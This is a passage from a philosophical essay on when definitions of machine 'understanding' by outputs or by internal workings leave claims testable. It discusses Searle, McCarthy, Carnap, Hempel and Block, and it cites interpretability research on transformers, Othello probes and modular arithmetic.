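McCarthy's criterion is stricter than that. He considers it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It has to distinguish the machine's present state from its other possible states, or from the states of other machines. "It believes the room is too cold" distinguishes a thermostat that is about to turn on the heating from one that isn't, and the statement is wrong if a working thermostat leaves the heating off. McCarthy also considers mental qualities one at a time. He allows that a thermostat may have beliefs, but says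 that the machines built by then rarely had beliefs about beliefs, and he considers humour and the appreciation of beauty much harder to model. So he makes many distinctions, though not the single one Searle wants between minds and everything else. He refuses to debate objections of the form "unless it also does X", which include Searle's objection that a thermostat's belief cannot be nervous, dogmatic or superstitious.

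McCarthy's draft letter suggests a way to exclude the stomach as well. In his *Scientific American* article, Searle had written that there is no limit to how people could interpret the symbols in the room. The man might take them for chess moves, and someone at the window might take them for stock-market predictions. McCarthy replied that Searle had "inadvertently" said something testable, and that it was wrong. An English message encoded by replacing each letter with another usually has only one solution once it is longer than about 20 letters. Someone who decides that the Chinese character for "dog" means IBM likewise has to read it as IBM every time, and the sentences soon stop making sense. A long Chinese conversation therefore has practically one workable reading, whereas nobody has shown that the workings of a stomach limit an observer to any particular reading. Searle could answer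 that this concerns how outsiders read the symbols, not whether anything in the room understands them. But it is still a principled difference between the room and the stomach, and Searle said there was none.

The thermostat argument works against anyone who counts all information processing as understanding, but it is weaker against a definition that demands more. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition excludes the stomach, which answers no questions, and counts the thermostat as understanding only within a scope about as wide as "Is this room below 20 °C?" Some people will find even that absurd, but it is a very small concession, and the claim "this system understands short stories" remains as easy to refute as before.

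### The many-mansions passage

Searle makes the charge that redefinition trivialises a claim in his answer to what he calls the many-mansions reply. Proponents of this reply argue that he wrongly assumes AI is only about digital and analogue computers, which merely happen to be the present technology. They argue that people will eventually build devices with whatever physical processes turn out to be essential for a mind, and that this will be artificial intelligence.

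Searle's only objection to this is that it trivialises strong AI by redefining it as "whatever artificially produces and explains cognition". The original thesis was the precise claim that mental processes are computational processes over formally defined elements. Without that thesis, he says, there is no longer "a testable hypothesis" for his objections to address.

The change is easiest to see in a pair of sentences:

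- Before the redefinition: running the right program produces cognition.
- After it: whatever artificially produces cognition produces cognition.

The earlier sentence names a means and a result, and the means might not bring about the result. The later one defines the means as whatever brings about the result, so the means cannot fail. Similarly, a firm might claim that its new alloy would hold up a bridge and then, after the bridge fell, explain that by "our alloy" it meant whatever would have held the bridge up.

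The redefinition leaves a claim that is not true by definition, namely that people will one day build a machine that understands. But this claim has no deadline, so no observation could refute it. It was also never in dispute, since Searle thought that an artificial machine with the right physical make-up could think. A person who gives the many-mansions reply is not necessarily cheating. An engineer who always used "artificial intelligence" for the goal of building a thinking machine by any method has redefined nothing, and nobody should expect an experiment to refute a goal, because a goal is not a hypothesis. Searle's complaint is fair only when somebody puts forward the thesis about programs and then defends it by switching to the goal.

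Searle objects to defining the means of producing cognition by the result to be achieved, and nothing in the passage concerns outputs. The redefinition keeps the full sense that Searle gives "cognition" and changes only what is supposed to produce it. It would be just as empty if everyone agreed to define cognition by brain chemistry. Conversely, a claim can define understanding by outputs and still name its means separately. For example, "This program will answer questions about any short story as well as a native speaker does" names the program as the means, and a run of silly answers would refute it.

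### Turning the charge on definitions by outputs

An output-only definition changes what counts as the result but not the means of producing it, so that "understands Chinese" comes to mean "answers like someone who understands Chinese". To show that this trivialises a claim, a critic needs an argument that isn't in the many-mansions passage, and there are two plausible candidates.

The critic might add that the claim picks out its systems by the same outputs that define the word, as the drug supplier's sentence did. A claim that does this is trivial, and anyone can check for it by replacing the word with its definition. "This program understands Chinese" passes the check, because the program might not produce the outputs that the definition requires.

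In his review for The New York Review of Books, Searle lists among the theses of strong AI that a system really has mental states if a competent expert is convinced that it does. He says that the Chinese room refutes this thesis, not that the thesis is trivial. His story is at least the right sort of objection if "has mental states" keeps its ordinary meaning, because the thesis could then be false. But if the phrase *means* "convinces a competent expert", the thesis is true by definition, so it has no counterexamples and the story can't refute it. Since the two objections apply to different readings, a critic has to find out what the speaker meant before choosing one.

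The critic might instead say that somebody first claimed understanding in the ordinary sense, switched to a claim about outputs when challenged, and went on talking as if the original claim had survived. The new claim is testable, but it isn't the one that interested people. This version of the charge assumes that ordinary understanding is more than outputs. The Chinese room was supposed to establish that, so here the charge is only as strong as that argument. It also assumes that the speaker really made the switch, which depends on what particular people said. According to Searle, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, claimed that computers understand in exactly the same sense as people. The charge would fit them if they had fallen back on matching outputs when challenged. It doesn't fit Turing, who announced that he was replacing one question with another. It also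 doesn't fit Leyton-Brown and Shoham, who say openly that they see nothing useful in understanding beyond its practical effects, though they may be wrong about that.

Near the end of his paper, Searle directly attacks definitions by outputs, complaining of a "residual behaviorism or operationalism" in AI and calling the Turing test typical of it. He objects that such definitions lead people to mistake a simulation for the real thing, although nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave them drenched. He doesn't say that the definitions make claims untestable. He says they lead to error, and a claim must have some content to be wrong.

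### Whether Searle's own criterion can be tested

Critics have applied Searle's demand for a testable hypothesis to his own claim that the room understands nothing. The room is defined so that its answers match a native speaker's, so no list of questions could distinguish the two. If a hypothesis must be testable, it is reasonable to ask what observation would count against Searle's.

Dennett put a broader version of this in his 1982 letter to The New York Review of Books. He reported that Searle had agreed in conversation that a program running on a silicon chip, or even on beer cans, could in principle do everything a brain does to control a body, including producing what the person says about their own feelings. Searle still held that the body might lack a mind, because the hardware might lack some further causal powers of the brain. Dennett asked where the effects of these powers would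 show up. Outsiders should be able to detect them if they are physical. If only the subject can notice them, Searle looks like a dualist, someone who thinks the mind is not physical, though he denied being one. Dennett thought that anything with all the causal powers of oxygen is oxygen, and that an artificial brain with all the control powers of a real one would be a mind in the only coherent sense.

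Searle did not think it absurd that two systems could behave alike when only one has a mind. He replied that a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed while working on different principles. He also called it a "testable, empirical" fact that human brains cause mental phenomena.

Searle's comparison with locomotives only partly supports his view. Anyone can open the two engines and find a boiler in one and a motor in the other, or open the door of the room and find a man with a rule book. Searle's view can therefore be connected with observation if the observer may look inside. Looking inside shows how a system works, but the observer still needs to know which ways of working produce understanding, and Searle says very little about this. He holds that any system with a mind must have causal powers equal to the brain's, and the abstract of his paper calls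 this a trivial consequence of the fact that brains cause minds. In a 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books, he denied that being made of transistors would by itself rule out consciousness, and again said only that the relevant powers would have to be present.

As a criterion, this has the same fault as the many-mansions reply. It identifies a cause only by its effect, since it amounts to saying that whatever understands must have whatever it takes to understand. Searle says that whether Martians with a different chemistry have minds is an empirical question, much like whether something other than chlorophyll can do photosynthesis. A chemist could answer the photosynthesis question by checking whether the thing makes sugar, but Searle gives no comparable test for the Martians. On his account, behaving as if they had minds would not settle the question, and a chemical match with us can't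 be the test because their chemistry is different by hypothesis. Searle himself, however, calls the criterion trivial and rests his case on the negative claim that no program is enough for understanding. He still relied on that case in 2014, when he reviewed Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence.

The negative claim is easier to test, as Harnad explains. Normally nobody can check from the inside whether another mind understands. But strong AI implies that anything running the right program understands, whatever it is made of, so a person could run the program and see whether they came to understand. Harnad calls this "Searle's Periscope". The test could in principle go either way, since the man might memorise the rules and find that he now understood the stories. Nobody has carried it out with a program good enough to pass for a Chinese speaker. Harnad grants that Searle's verdict is not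 a proof, but he considers it the only plausible prediction from what we know about people.

The periscope works only on a system whose understanding is supposed to come from its program alone. Searle thought his argument also covered a robot, and imagined himself inside one, with some of his symbols coming from a camera and others moving its arms. Harnad replies that if the non-computational parts matter, the man is no longer the whole system, so his failure to understand doesn't show that the system fails to understand. The test also assumes that understanding is conscious, so that the man would notice if he had it.

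Defenders of the systems reply can also object that the result relies on the man's answer in English when it should rely on the system's answer in Chinese. Suppose someone passes in a question in Chinese asking whether the reader understands Chinese. The reply will mean "yes", because the answers match a native speaker's, but the man will say "no" if asked the same question in English. Searle treats the English answer as decisive. McCarthy would say that it came from Man1, and that the systems reply never claimed Man1 understood Chinese.

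## When a definition leaves a claim with no content

Searle's complaint about redefinition applies to only some definitions by outputs, and a little logic is enough to show which ones. The claim that a model understands algebra is a useful example because few people have strong feelings about it. Suppose the examiners have two tests, each with 100 questions and a pass mark of 80. Test 1 has equations to solve, such as 3*x* + 5 = 20. Test 2 has word problems, such as working out the ages of a mother and her daughter from two facts about them.

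### Systems that nobody has tested

With only the equations to go by, an examiner might offer this definition:

*x* understands algebra if and only if, when *x* takes test 1, *x* passes it.

A lot depends on how one reads "when" in this definition. In elementary logic, a conditional of the form "if A, then B" is false only if A is true and B is false. If "when" is read this way, a model falls short of the definition only if it takes the test and fails. A model that never takes the test therefore counts as understanding algebra, and so does any object that can't take a test, such as a teaspoon.

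Rudolf Carnap's *Testability and Meaning* (1936) contains the standard example of this problem. Carnap, a philosopher who wanted to tie the language of science to observation, was trying to define words such as "soluble" and "fragile", which describe how a thing reacts under certain conditions. He considers a wooden match that he burned up the day before. The match was made of wood, so it was not soluble in water. But if "soluble" means "dissolves whenever anyone puts it into water", the match was soluble, because nobody ever put it into water and now nobody can.

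Psychologists' definitions can go wrong in the same way. In 1946 Tolman and two colleagues described what it means to say that a rat expects food at a certain place. The experimenter trains a hungry rat on one path, then blocks that path and opens several others. If the rat expects food at the place, it runs down the path that points straight there. Carl Hempel observed in *The Theoretician's Dilemma* that if this is a definition using a plain conditional, every rat that has never been in the maze expects food there, whatever it does. A safety rule of the same form, in which a model is safe if it passes whenever anyone tests it, would approve every untested model.

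One repair is to require that the system has taken the test and passed. Under this definition, no untested system understands algebra, and a pupil who has practised for a year does not understand it until she passes the exam. Carnap disliked both versions because they decide every untested case, the first with a yes and the second with a no, when a scientist would rather leave those cases open until there is some evidence.

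Another repair is to say that *x* *would* pass if it took the test. This is what most people mean, and what safety researchers usually mean by "capable". Hempel considered a version in which the test conditions have to cause the response, but set it aside because he thought causal necessity was not clear enough. That is a serious difficulty for a logician, but it matters less to an examiner, who can check the prediction that an untested model would pass by giving it the test. The only exceptions are cases like the match, such as when a developer deletes every copy of a model before anyone tests it.

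### One test, then two

Carnap's own solution was to stop asking for a complete definition. He introduced such words with what he called reduction sentences, which fix the use of a word only for things that meet the test conditions. For the equations, the sentence is:

(1) If *x* takes test 1, then *x* understands algebra if and only if *x* passes test 1.

Sentence (1) now puts the condition about taking the test first, which solves the problem with the teaspoon. The sentence is true of the teaspoon because the teaspoon never takes the test, but nothing follows about whether the teaspoon understands algebra. Hempel thought Tolman had intended this form all along, since Tolman and his colleagues went on to say that a rat does *not* expect food if, under the same conditions, it does not run down that path.

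Further laws can reduce the number of undecided cases. Carnap suggested one for his match, that two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble. Other pieces of wood have not dissolved in water, so the burnt match was insoluble. A similar law for models is that exact copies either all understand algebra or all fail to. If one copy passes the test, an examiner can then apply the word "understands" to an untested or deleted copy. Whether a new model understands algebra remains undecided if no related model has been tested. According to Carnap, scientists discover such laws among tested cases, where the laws might have turned out false, and then decide to extend them to untested cases.

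Leaving cases open also makes a word easier to extend. If psychologists define intelligence completely by a test that requires reading, they have to replace the definition with one that contradicts it when they want to study infants or animals. If they use a reduction sentence instead, they can add a second one. Hempel, who gives this example, did not think it a decisive objection to complete definitions, because replacing a definition is not illogical. But anyone who replaces one has to check which of their old claims are still true.

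Sentence (1) cannot be wrong, because whatever the scores are, the examiners can follow it by applying "understands algebra" to the systems that pass and no others. Carnap therefore classed sentences of this form as conventions with no factual content. A single test-based definition makes no predictions on its own, even about which systems will pass.

He was assuming that the word had no meaning before the sentence introduced it. That is reasonable for a newly coined term, but "understands" is an old word. If it keeps its ordinary meaning in (1), the sentence is a substantial claim about how good the test is, and Searle would say it is false.

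Now suppose the examiners add the word problems:

(2) If *x* takes test 2, then *x* understands algebra if and only if *x* passes test 2.

Taken alone, this is as empty as (1). But suppose that *x* takes both tests:

- By (1), *x* understands algebra if and only if it passes test 1.
- By (2), *x* understands algebra if and only if it passes test 2.
- So *x* passes test 1 if and only if it passes test 2.

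This holds for any *x*, which gives a general law:

(3) Anything that takes both tests passes both or fails both.

The resulting claim no longer contains the word "understands", and it could easily be false. A traditional computer algebra program, which manipulates equations by fixed rules, would do very well on test 1 but could not read test 2. So two sentences that look like definitions together imply a factual claim that neither implies alone. Hempel remarked that a set of reduction sentences normally both gives a word its meaning and describes the world, though people often draw a sharp line between the two.

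Anyone who uses one word for two tests makes an empirical claim, even if they don't intend to. Bridgman's condition for giving two procedures the same name was that they agree wherever both apply. *Operationism*, a set of lecture notes from Michigan Tech, attributes to Hempel the point that this condition already implies an empirical generalisation.

The numbers below are invented. They show how 40 models might do if all of them took both tests.

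| Invented results | Passed test 2 (word problems) | Failed test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed test 1 (equations) | 21 | 6 |
| Failed test 1 | 2 | 11 |

If (3) were true, the 6 and the 2 would both be zero, so these results refute it. They are still consistent with the weaker claim that the tests usually agree. The tests agree on 32 of the 40 models, and would agree on about 21 if passing one were unrelated to passing the other.

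Six of the eight mismatched models solved the equations but failed the word problems. Rule (1) implies that these six understand algebra, and rule (2) implies that they don't. Carnap pointed out that a language containing both rules becomes inconsistent in such a case. The examiners could stop using test 2 as a criterion, or follow Bridgman and use a separate word for each test. Either change removes the contradiction, but it also removes the prediction, because each word then has only one test. A better option is to weaken "if and only if" to "usually", which keeps some of the prediction.

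They might instead try to explain the mismatches away. Hempel reports Carnap's later point that a magnetic needle shows the current in a nearby wire only if nothing, such as a magnetic storm, disturbs it. Similarly, the six models may have run out of time on the word problems. That would be a fair reason to discount their results if the examiners could confirm it separately, for example by checking how many questions each model reached. But if the only sign of a disturbance is that the two tests disagree, no result can refute (3) any longer.

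### How much two or more tests rule out

The more tests a word has, the more content it has. Two pass-or-fail tests have four possible patterns of results, and (3) rules out two of them. Four tests have 16 patterns, and using a single word for all four rules out 14, leaving only passing every test and failing every test. Carnap's example was electric current. A physicist can measure it by the heat it produces in the wire, the swing of a magnetic needle, the silver it separates out of a solution or the hydrogen it releases from water. Using one term for all four measurements commits her to predictions such as how much silver will appear in a minute when the needle swings by a given amount.

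It also matters how different the tests are. If test 2 were test 1 with its questions reordered, (3) would still rule out two patterns, but hardly anyone would have expected to see them. The computer algebra program is a difficult case for (3) because solving an equation and reading a paragraph require different skills.

In practice few people would insist that any one test is both necessary and sufficient for understanding. They are more likely to have a hard test that they consider enough to show understanding, and an easy one that they think anybody who understands must pass. Carnap allowed for this with pairs of one-way sentences. For example:

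- If *x* takes a competition paper and passes, *x* understands algebra.
- If *x* tries to solve 2*x* = 6 and fails, *x* does not understand algebra.

Together these imply nothing that passes the competition paper will fail on 2*x* = 6. They rule out only this pattern, but Leyton-Brown and Shoham mention it as a worry.

Even a single test can yield a prediction if a system takes it more than once. The argument so far has assumed that each system takes each test once. If (1) applies to every sitting, each sitting works like a separate test for the same word, and (1) implies that a system that passes once will pass every time. Carnap's own sentence for "soluble" has this form, because it covers any time at which somebody puts the thing into water. Strictly, it implies that a thing that fails to dissolve in water once will never dissolve in water.

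### Carnap's later division of a theory

There is no good way to say which of (1) and (2) is the definition and which is the factual claim, because they have content only together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* notes that none of the formal accounts of theoretical words sorts a theory's individual axioms into definitions and factual claims. Hempel had nearly persuaded Carnap that this sorting was impossible for such words.

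Carnap found another way to make the division and presented it in a lecture at Santa Barbara in December 1959, which Psillos (2000) published in *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'*. It uses a device that the British philosopher Frank Ramsey had proposed thirty years earlier. Take the theory that consists of (1) and (2), and replace "understands algebra" with "has a certain property". Carnap's two parts are then:

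- *The factual part.* There is some property that belongs, among systems that take test 1, to exactly those that pass it, and among systems that take test 2, to exactly those that pass it.
- *The stipulated part.* If there is such a property, understanding algebra is one.

The two parts together are logically equivalent to the original theory. The factual part is true exactly when no system passes one test and fails the other, so it has the same content as (3). If the theory contains only (1), the factual part is just the statement that, among the systems that take test 1, some property belongs to exactly those that pass. Passing test 1 is such a property, so the statement is true whatever the results are.

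Hempel and Quine both called Carnap's method ingenious but still saw little point in distinguishing a theory's stipulated part from its factual part, because scientists may give up either when the evidence goes against the theory. Psillos replies that Carnap never claimed the stipulated part was beyond revision. Carnap was separating the parts of a theory as it stands at a given time. That is enough for an examiner, who needs to know what a claim rules out when it is tested and can separate the parts again if someone later changes the wording.

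### What a claim adds to the definition

People rarely assert only what a definition states. Suppose "understands algebra" means having passed test 1, and a model has scored 86 on it. People might then make very different claims, and most of them could be wrong.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| It passed test 1, so it understands algebra. | Nothing, once the score is accepted |
| It would pass test 1 again. | A failure when it retakes the test |
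| It would pass a test of 100 new equations. | A failure on new equations of the agreed kind |
| It would pass test 2. | A failure on the word problems |
| By the end of 2030, somebody will publish a passing result on both tests for a program that runs on a school calculator. | The end of 2030 with no such result |

The claim in the top row restates the test result. It can sound like a discovery because "understands algebra" suggests much more than "scored at least 80 on these 100 questions", and a listener who assumes the rest has gone beyond the definition without noticing. Finding a marking error would refute the reported score, but it would not show that a system could pass the test without understanding algebra.

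Claims about repetition are modest but not trivial, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model has an 81% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others. It will reach the pass mark of 80 only about two times in three, so someone who says that it "passes test 1" after one successful run will often be wrong about the next. A better claim is that the model passes at least nine times in ten, backed by enough runs to check this. Still, a look-up table that holds the 100 answers would pass every time.

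New equations would catch the look-up table, but the claim has to say how new they may be. Replacing 3*x* + 5 = 20 with 3*y* + 5 = 20 is a small change, and adding fractions or a second unknown is a larger one. If nobody fixes the range in advance, the claimant can say after each failure that the question was not of the same kind. A claim that covers a whole range can never be fully established. Hempel's example is a magnet, defined as something that attracts every iron object in its vicinity. No finite number of trials proves that a bar is a magnet, since there is always another piece of iron, but one piece that it fails to attract proves that it is not. Similarly, one wrong answer refutes "This model solves every linear equation with whole-number coefficients", but no finite number of right answers proves it. "It gets at least 80% of them right" is harder to refute, because doing so takes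 a random sample and some statistics.

The prediction about word problems goes furthest beyond the definition and doesn't follow from it logically, so any support has to come from experience with other systems. In the invented table, 21 of the 27 models that passed the equations (about 78%) also passed the word problems. If that were all anyone knew, it would be reasonable to expect this model to pass test 2, but not to be certain. The computer algebra program refutes the general law that whatever passes test 1 also passes test 2, but only this model's own result on test 2 could refute the prediction about it.

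A forecast that something will exist is testable only if it specifies a deadline and a published result. Without a deadline, "a calculator program will one day understand algebra" can be confirmed but never refuted. Adding a deadline of 2030 helps, but nobody can examine every program written by then. People can check the forecast if it says that a result showing such a program will be published by 2030.

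Untested cases can also decide a forecast before anyone has built anything. Under the plain conditional definition, the forecast that a calculator program will understand algebra has already come true, because any calculator game that nobody has ever given an algebra test counts as understanding algebra, even if it can't do any. Under the definition that requires a system to have taken the test and passed, a government could keep the forecast from coming true by banning the test, however good programs became at algebra.

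### Which definitions remove content

Searle's charge is right about a definition by outputs when the claim reports only the outputs that the definition mentions. It is also right when tests disagree and people quietly drop one of them, because they keep using the word after giving up the prediction. The charge is wrong when the definition covers a wide range of questions, most of which nobody has asked, or when a word has two or more different tests and people keep all of them even if the results disagree.

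The same is true of tests that examine a model's internals rather than its outputs. Suppose an examiner looked inside a model for a particular mechanism and declared that any system with the mechanism understands algebra. That declaration alone would be as empty as sentence (1). It would rule things out if she added that systems with the mechanism also pass test 2, or that systems without it fail on new equations.

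## The case for defining understanding by internal workings

Anyone arguing that understanding depends on how a system produces its answers needs an example in which the answers are right but the workings are clearly inadequate. Searle offered the Chinese room, but his critics could reply that the room as a whole understood Chinese. Ned Block described a machine so simple that this reply has little appeal in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

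Block used the name "psychologism" for the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing behind it. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason, not being cleverer than someone else. He defended this view by trying to refute the best definition of intelligence he could construct based only on outputs.

Block started from Turing's test and removed the human judge, because people are too easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum had written a 200-line program that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words. It might answer a remark about someone's father with "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block supposed, for the sake of argument, that somebody could define a "sensible" reply without relying on a judge. He also required only the capacity to give sensible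 replies, so that people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid still count as intelligent. Under the resulting definition, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks.

### A conversation on tape

Block's machine satisfies this definition. Suppose that a conversation lasts at most an hour. People can type only so many sentences in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A large team with a very large grant lists every conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. They record the list on tape, and the machine uses it as follows:

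1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the conversations on the tape that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence.

Block concluded that his machine, which can hold an hour-long conversation, "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, someone on the team that built it thought of the pun and wrote it down. A two-way radio also gives sensible replies, but only because a person at the other end hears the questions. Nobody hears the questions put to Block's machine, so the machine itself has the capacity to answer them, which is all the definition requires.

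Block rules out only one way of producing answers, so his conclusion leaves room for minds unlike ours. He imagined that we met Martians who wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed. If we then learned that they processed information quite differently from us, he thought it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they were intelligent.

Block also considered the charge that he was merely giving "intelligent" a new meaning, one that includes what goes on inside. He replied with the story of Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that they are playing each other. Anyone who learns this stops treating his brilliant chess as evidence of intelligence. Block took this to show that the ordinary concept already allows for misleading performances. That is a good answer to the charge, but a test could expose Jones by making him play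 a single grandmaster, and no similar test would expose the machine during its hour of conversation. The machine has nothing left to say after the hour, but Block pointed out that the team could record longer conversations, and that no person could keep talking for five hundred years either.

Block was less sure what the machine lacks. He called it "richness" of information processing, suggested that it might involve abstract principles of learning and problem solving, and wished he could say more. He compared himself to someone who has no theory of life but can still reject a definition that counts paper clips as alive. But an examiner applying his view to a real model learns only that a pure look-up table does not qualify.

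### The size of the tape

An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. Block supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them make sense and that an hour's conversation takes about 100 sentences. The number of possible conversations is then

(10^15)^100 = 10^1500

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Storing the replies as a branching tree would avoid much of the duplication. If the interrogator types half the sentences and the team writes one reply to each, the tree has (10^15)^50 = 10^750 branches, which is still hopeless.

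Block answered that his machine only has to be logically possible, because the definition is about what intelligence is. If "bird" meant "animal that flies", a flying pig would be a bird, and that is a good objection to the definition even though no pigs fly. He added that physics had not ruled out infinitely divisible matter, which would allow a tape of any length to fit inside a head. A machine that only had to talk as well as most people do, with their lapses of attention, might also manage with far fewer stored conversations and some of Weizenbaum's tricks.

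Daniel Dennett suggested amending the definition to require that a system produce sensible replies without an explosive growth in the resources it needs. Block replied that this concedes the argument, since the new requirement is a condition on how the system works inside.

I think Block is right about the definition, but the size of the tape matters a great deal when testing a real system. Suppose a hospital stocks 2,000 drugs. They form 1,999,000 pairs, and an ordinary computer can easily store a verdict on each, so a perfect score on pairs is no evidence that a model does more than look up answers. The same drugs form about 265 trillion sets of five, and nobody has a verdict on each of those. A model that did well on a random sample of them could not just be looking up a verdict for each set. It might only be checking the ten pairs in each set against a table, which would miss a danger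 that arises only when three drugs combine. A good score over a wide scope is therefore evidence about a system's workings, but it may leave several explanations open.

### Reading the difference from the answers

In the example of the falling objects, Dr Decode holds what Chen and colleagues call a model-based account, which defines understanding by internal properties such as representations or algorithms. Dr Benchmark holds an ability-based account, which defines it by performance. People can add requirements to either account, such as the right history or conscious experience.

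LOOK-UP, the table of past observations, scored 83% on the scientists' test, and EQUATION, which uses *d* = ½ *g* *t*², scored 76%. To see what the internal difference is worth, suppose that the table covers falls of one, two, three and four seconds, and that the objects fall in a vacuum, where the formula is exact. A third system, PATCHED, has the same table but draws a straight line between neighbouring entries and extends the last line past the end. With *g* at 9.8 metres per second squared, the three systems give these distances:

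| Time of fall | LOOK-UP | PATCHED | EQUATION |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 19.6 m | 19.6 m | 19.6 m |
| 2.5 s | no answer | 31.9 m | 30.6 m |
| 3 s | 44.1 m | 44.1 m | 44.1 m |
| 10 s | no answer | 284 m | 490 m |

For whole numbers of seconds up to four, nobody could tell the systems apart. At two and a half seconds, LOOK-UP fails, but PATCHED's answer is only about 4% too high, which a lenient marker might accept. At ten seconds, PATCHED's answer is wrong by more than 200 metres.

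Chen and colleagues agree that an ability-based account can favour EQUATION once the test includes such times, so the outputs are enough to separate the systems. Looking inside the systems helps to find which times to test. Someone who knew only the two scores would expect LOOK-UP to do better at two and a half seconds as well. Reading the formula also shows that EQUATION will overestimate how far a feather falls, because it has no term for air resistance.

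Dr Benchmark still has to infer a general ability from a finite list of results, and must decide whether EQUATION's results show that it understands falling objects or only falling objects in a vacuum. Dr Decode still has to say which internal properties matter and find a reliable way to detect them, which is easy with a one-line formula and much harder with a neural network.

### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

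Chen and colleagues describe one view on which a model that includes Newton's laws of motion is deeper than a model that includes only Kepler's laws of planetary orbits, because Kepler's laws follow from Newton's. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a neural network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned Newton's laws.

They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and wrote each as a sequence of positions. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. The transformer had 109 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small for a language model. Its predictions were almost perfect on solar systems it had not seen, with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 means the predictions match exactly.

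Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

*F* = *G* *m*₁ *m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. If the network had organised its predictions around masses, positions and velocities, as Newton did, it should have been quick to learn forces from a few examples. Vafa and colleagues gave it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as further training, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

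They then trained it on forces from a much larger set of simulated systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best fit the network's predictions. On five samples of those predictions, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), which doesn't depend on the distance to the sun. As a check, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that predicts from the most similar known cases. The program recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions all five times.

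That comparison is a little unfair to the network, which had to infer the masses. A light planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a heavy sun, so its mass is hard to infer from its positions. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two true force values from each test system in the training data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the search still found a nonsensical formula. In a small trial, three commercial language models from 2025 also made mostly poor force predictions, but nobody had told them that the numbers were forces, and they are now old.

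The network seems to be similar to PATCHED but more sophisticated, excellent at orbits and unreliable when the question changes. Vafa and colleagues found this by judging its outputs after further training rather than by looking inside it, partly because the internal mechanisms of large models are hard to interpret and may not reflect how a model behaves on new data. Dr Benchmark could therefore accept their result without changing his view. They took only a hypothesis about the network's workings from Dr Decode, and it led them to ask about forces.

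### Changing a model from the inside

Other researchers do open the network. They change something in it and check whether its answers change in the way their hypothesis predicts. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, review many such experiments and argue that they support three kinds of understanding:

- *Conceptual understanding:* one internal pattern connects many descriptions of the same thing.
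- *State-of-the-world understanding:* the model represents facts and can keep track of changes.
- *Principled understanding:* a compact rule replaces a stock of memorised cases.

Definitions of understanding based on internal workings require a pattern inside the model that appears at the right moments and also has a causal role in what the model does. For example, Templeton and colleagues found a pattern in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that became active at mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and at pictures of it. When the researchers forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model claimed to be the bridge.

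A more precise experiment used the board game Othello. A player who places a disc flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds each square. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves until it reliably produced legal next moves. They then trained a probe, a second small network that reads information from the first one's internal activity, to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. Its error rate was as low as 1.7%. When the researchers altered the activity so that a black disc registered as white, the model produced moves that were legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one.

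Nanda and colleagues studied a network as it stopped memorising. They trained it to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 = 126 comes out as 13. The network soon got all its training sums right and did badly on the others, much as a look-up table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. By then it was treating each number as a rotation:

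- 55 is 55/113 of a full turn, or about 175.2°.
- 71 is 71/113 of a full turn, or about 226.2°.
- Together they make 401.4°, which points the same way as 41.4°.
- 41.4° is 13/113 of a full turn, so the answer is 13.

On a single circle, 12 and 14 score almost as well as 13, so the network combined circles turning at five different speeds.

The researchers tracked the change by disabling the rotation mechanism at various points in training to see how well memorisation did without it. They also disabled everything else to see how well the mechanism did alone. The mechanism had formed before accuracy on the unseen sums became nearly perfect, while the network was still removing what it had memorised. So someone who knew what to look for could have predicted the improvement before it fully showed in the scores. This is better evidence for the model-based account than a correct explanation after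 the fact.

The same approach works, more crudely, on larger models. Merullo and colleagues (2025) removed parameters that matter a lot for a few inputs but little on average. The models became much worse at reciting training text and at answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept their ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a passage they were given. This result would be surprising if a single kind of process produced all the answers.

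### Information that a model holds but does not use

A probe that finds information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. The list of moves in an Othello game completely determines the board, so a powerful enough probe could work out the board from the list alone. A probe that recovers the board from a model's activity may therefore be computing part of the answer itself. Li and colleagues' simplest probes failed, and only more complex ones succeeded. Nanda and colleagues later got simple probes to work by labeling the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". As Vafa and colleagues point out, if a probe can read several different descriptions of the board from the same activity, its success doesn't show which one the model relies on.

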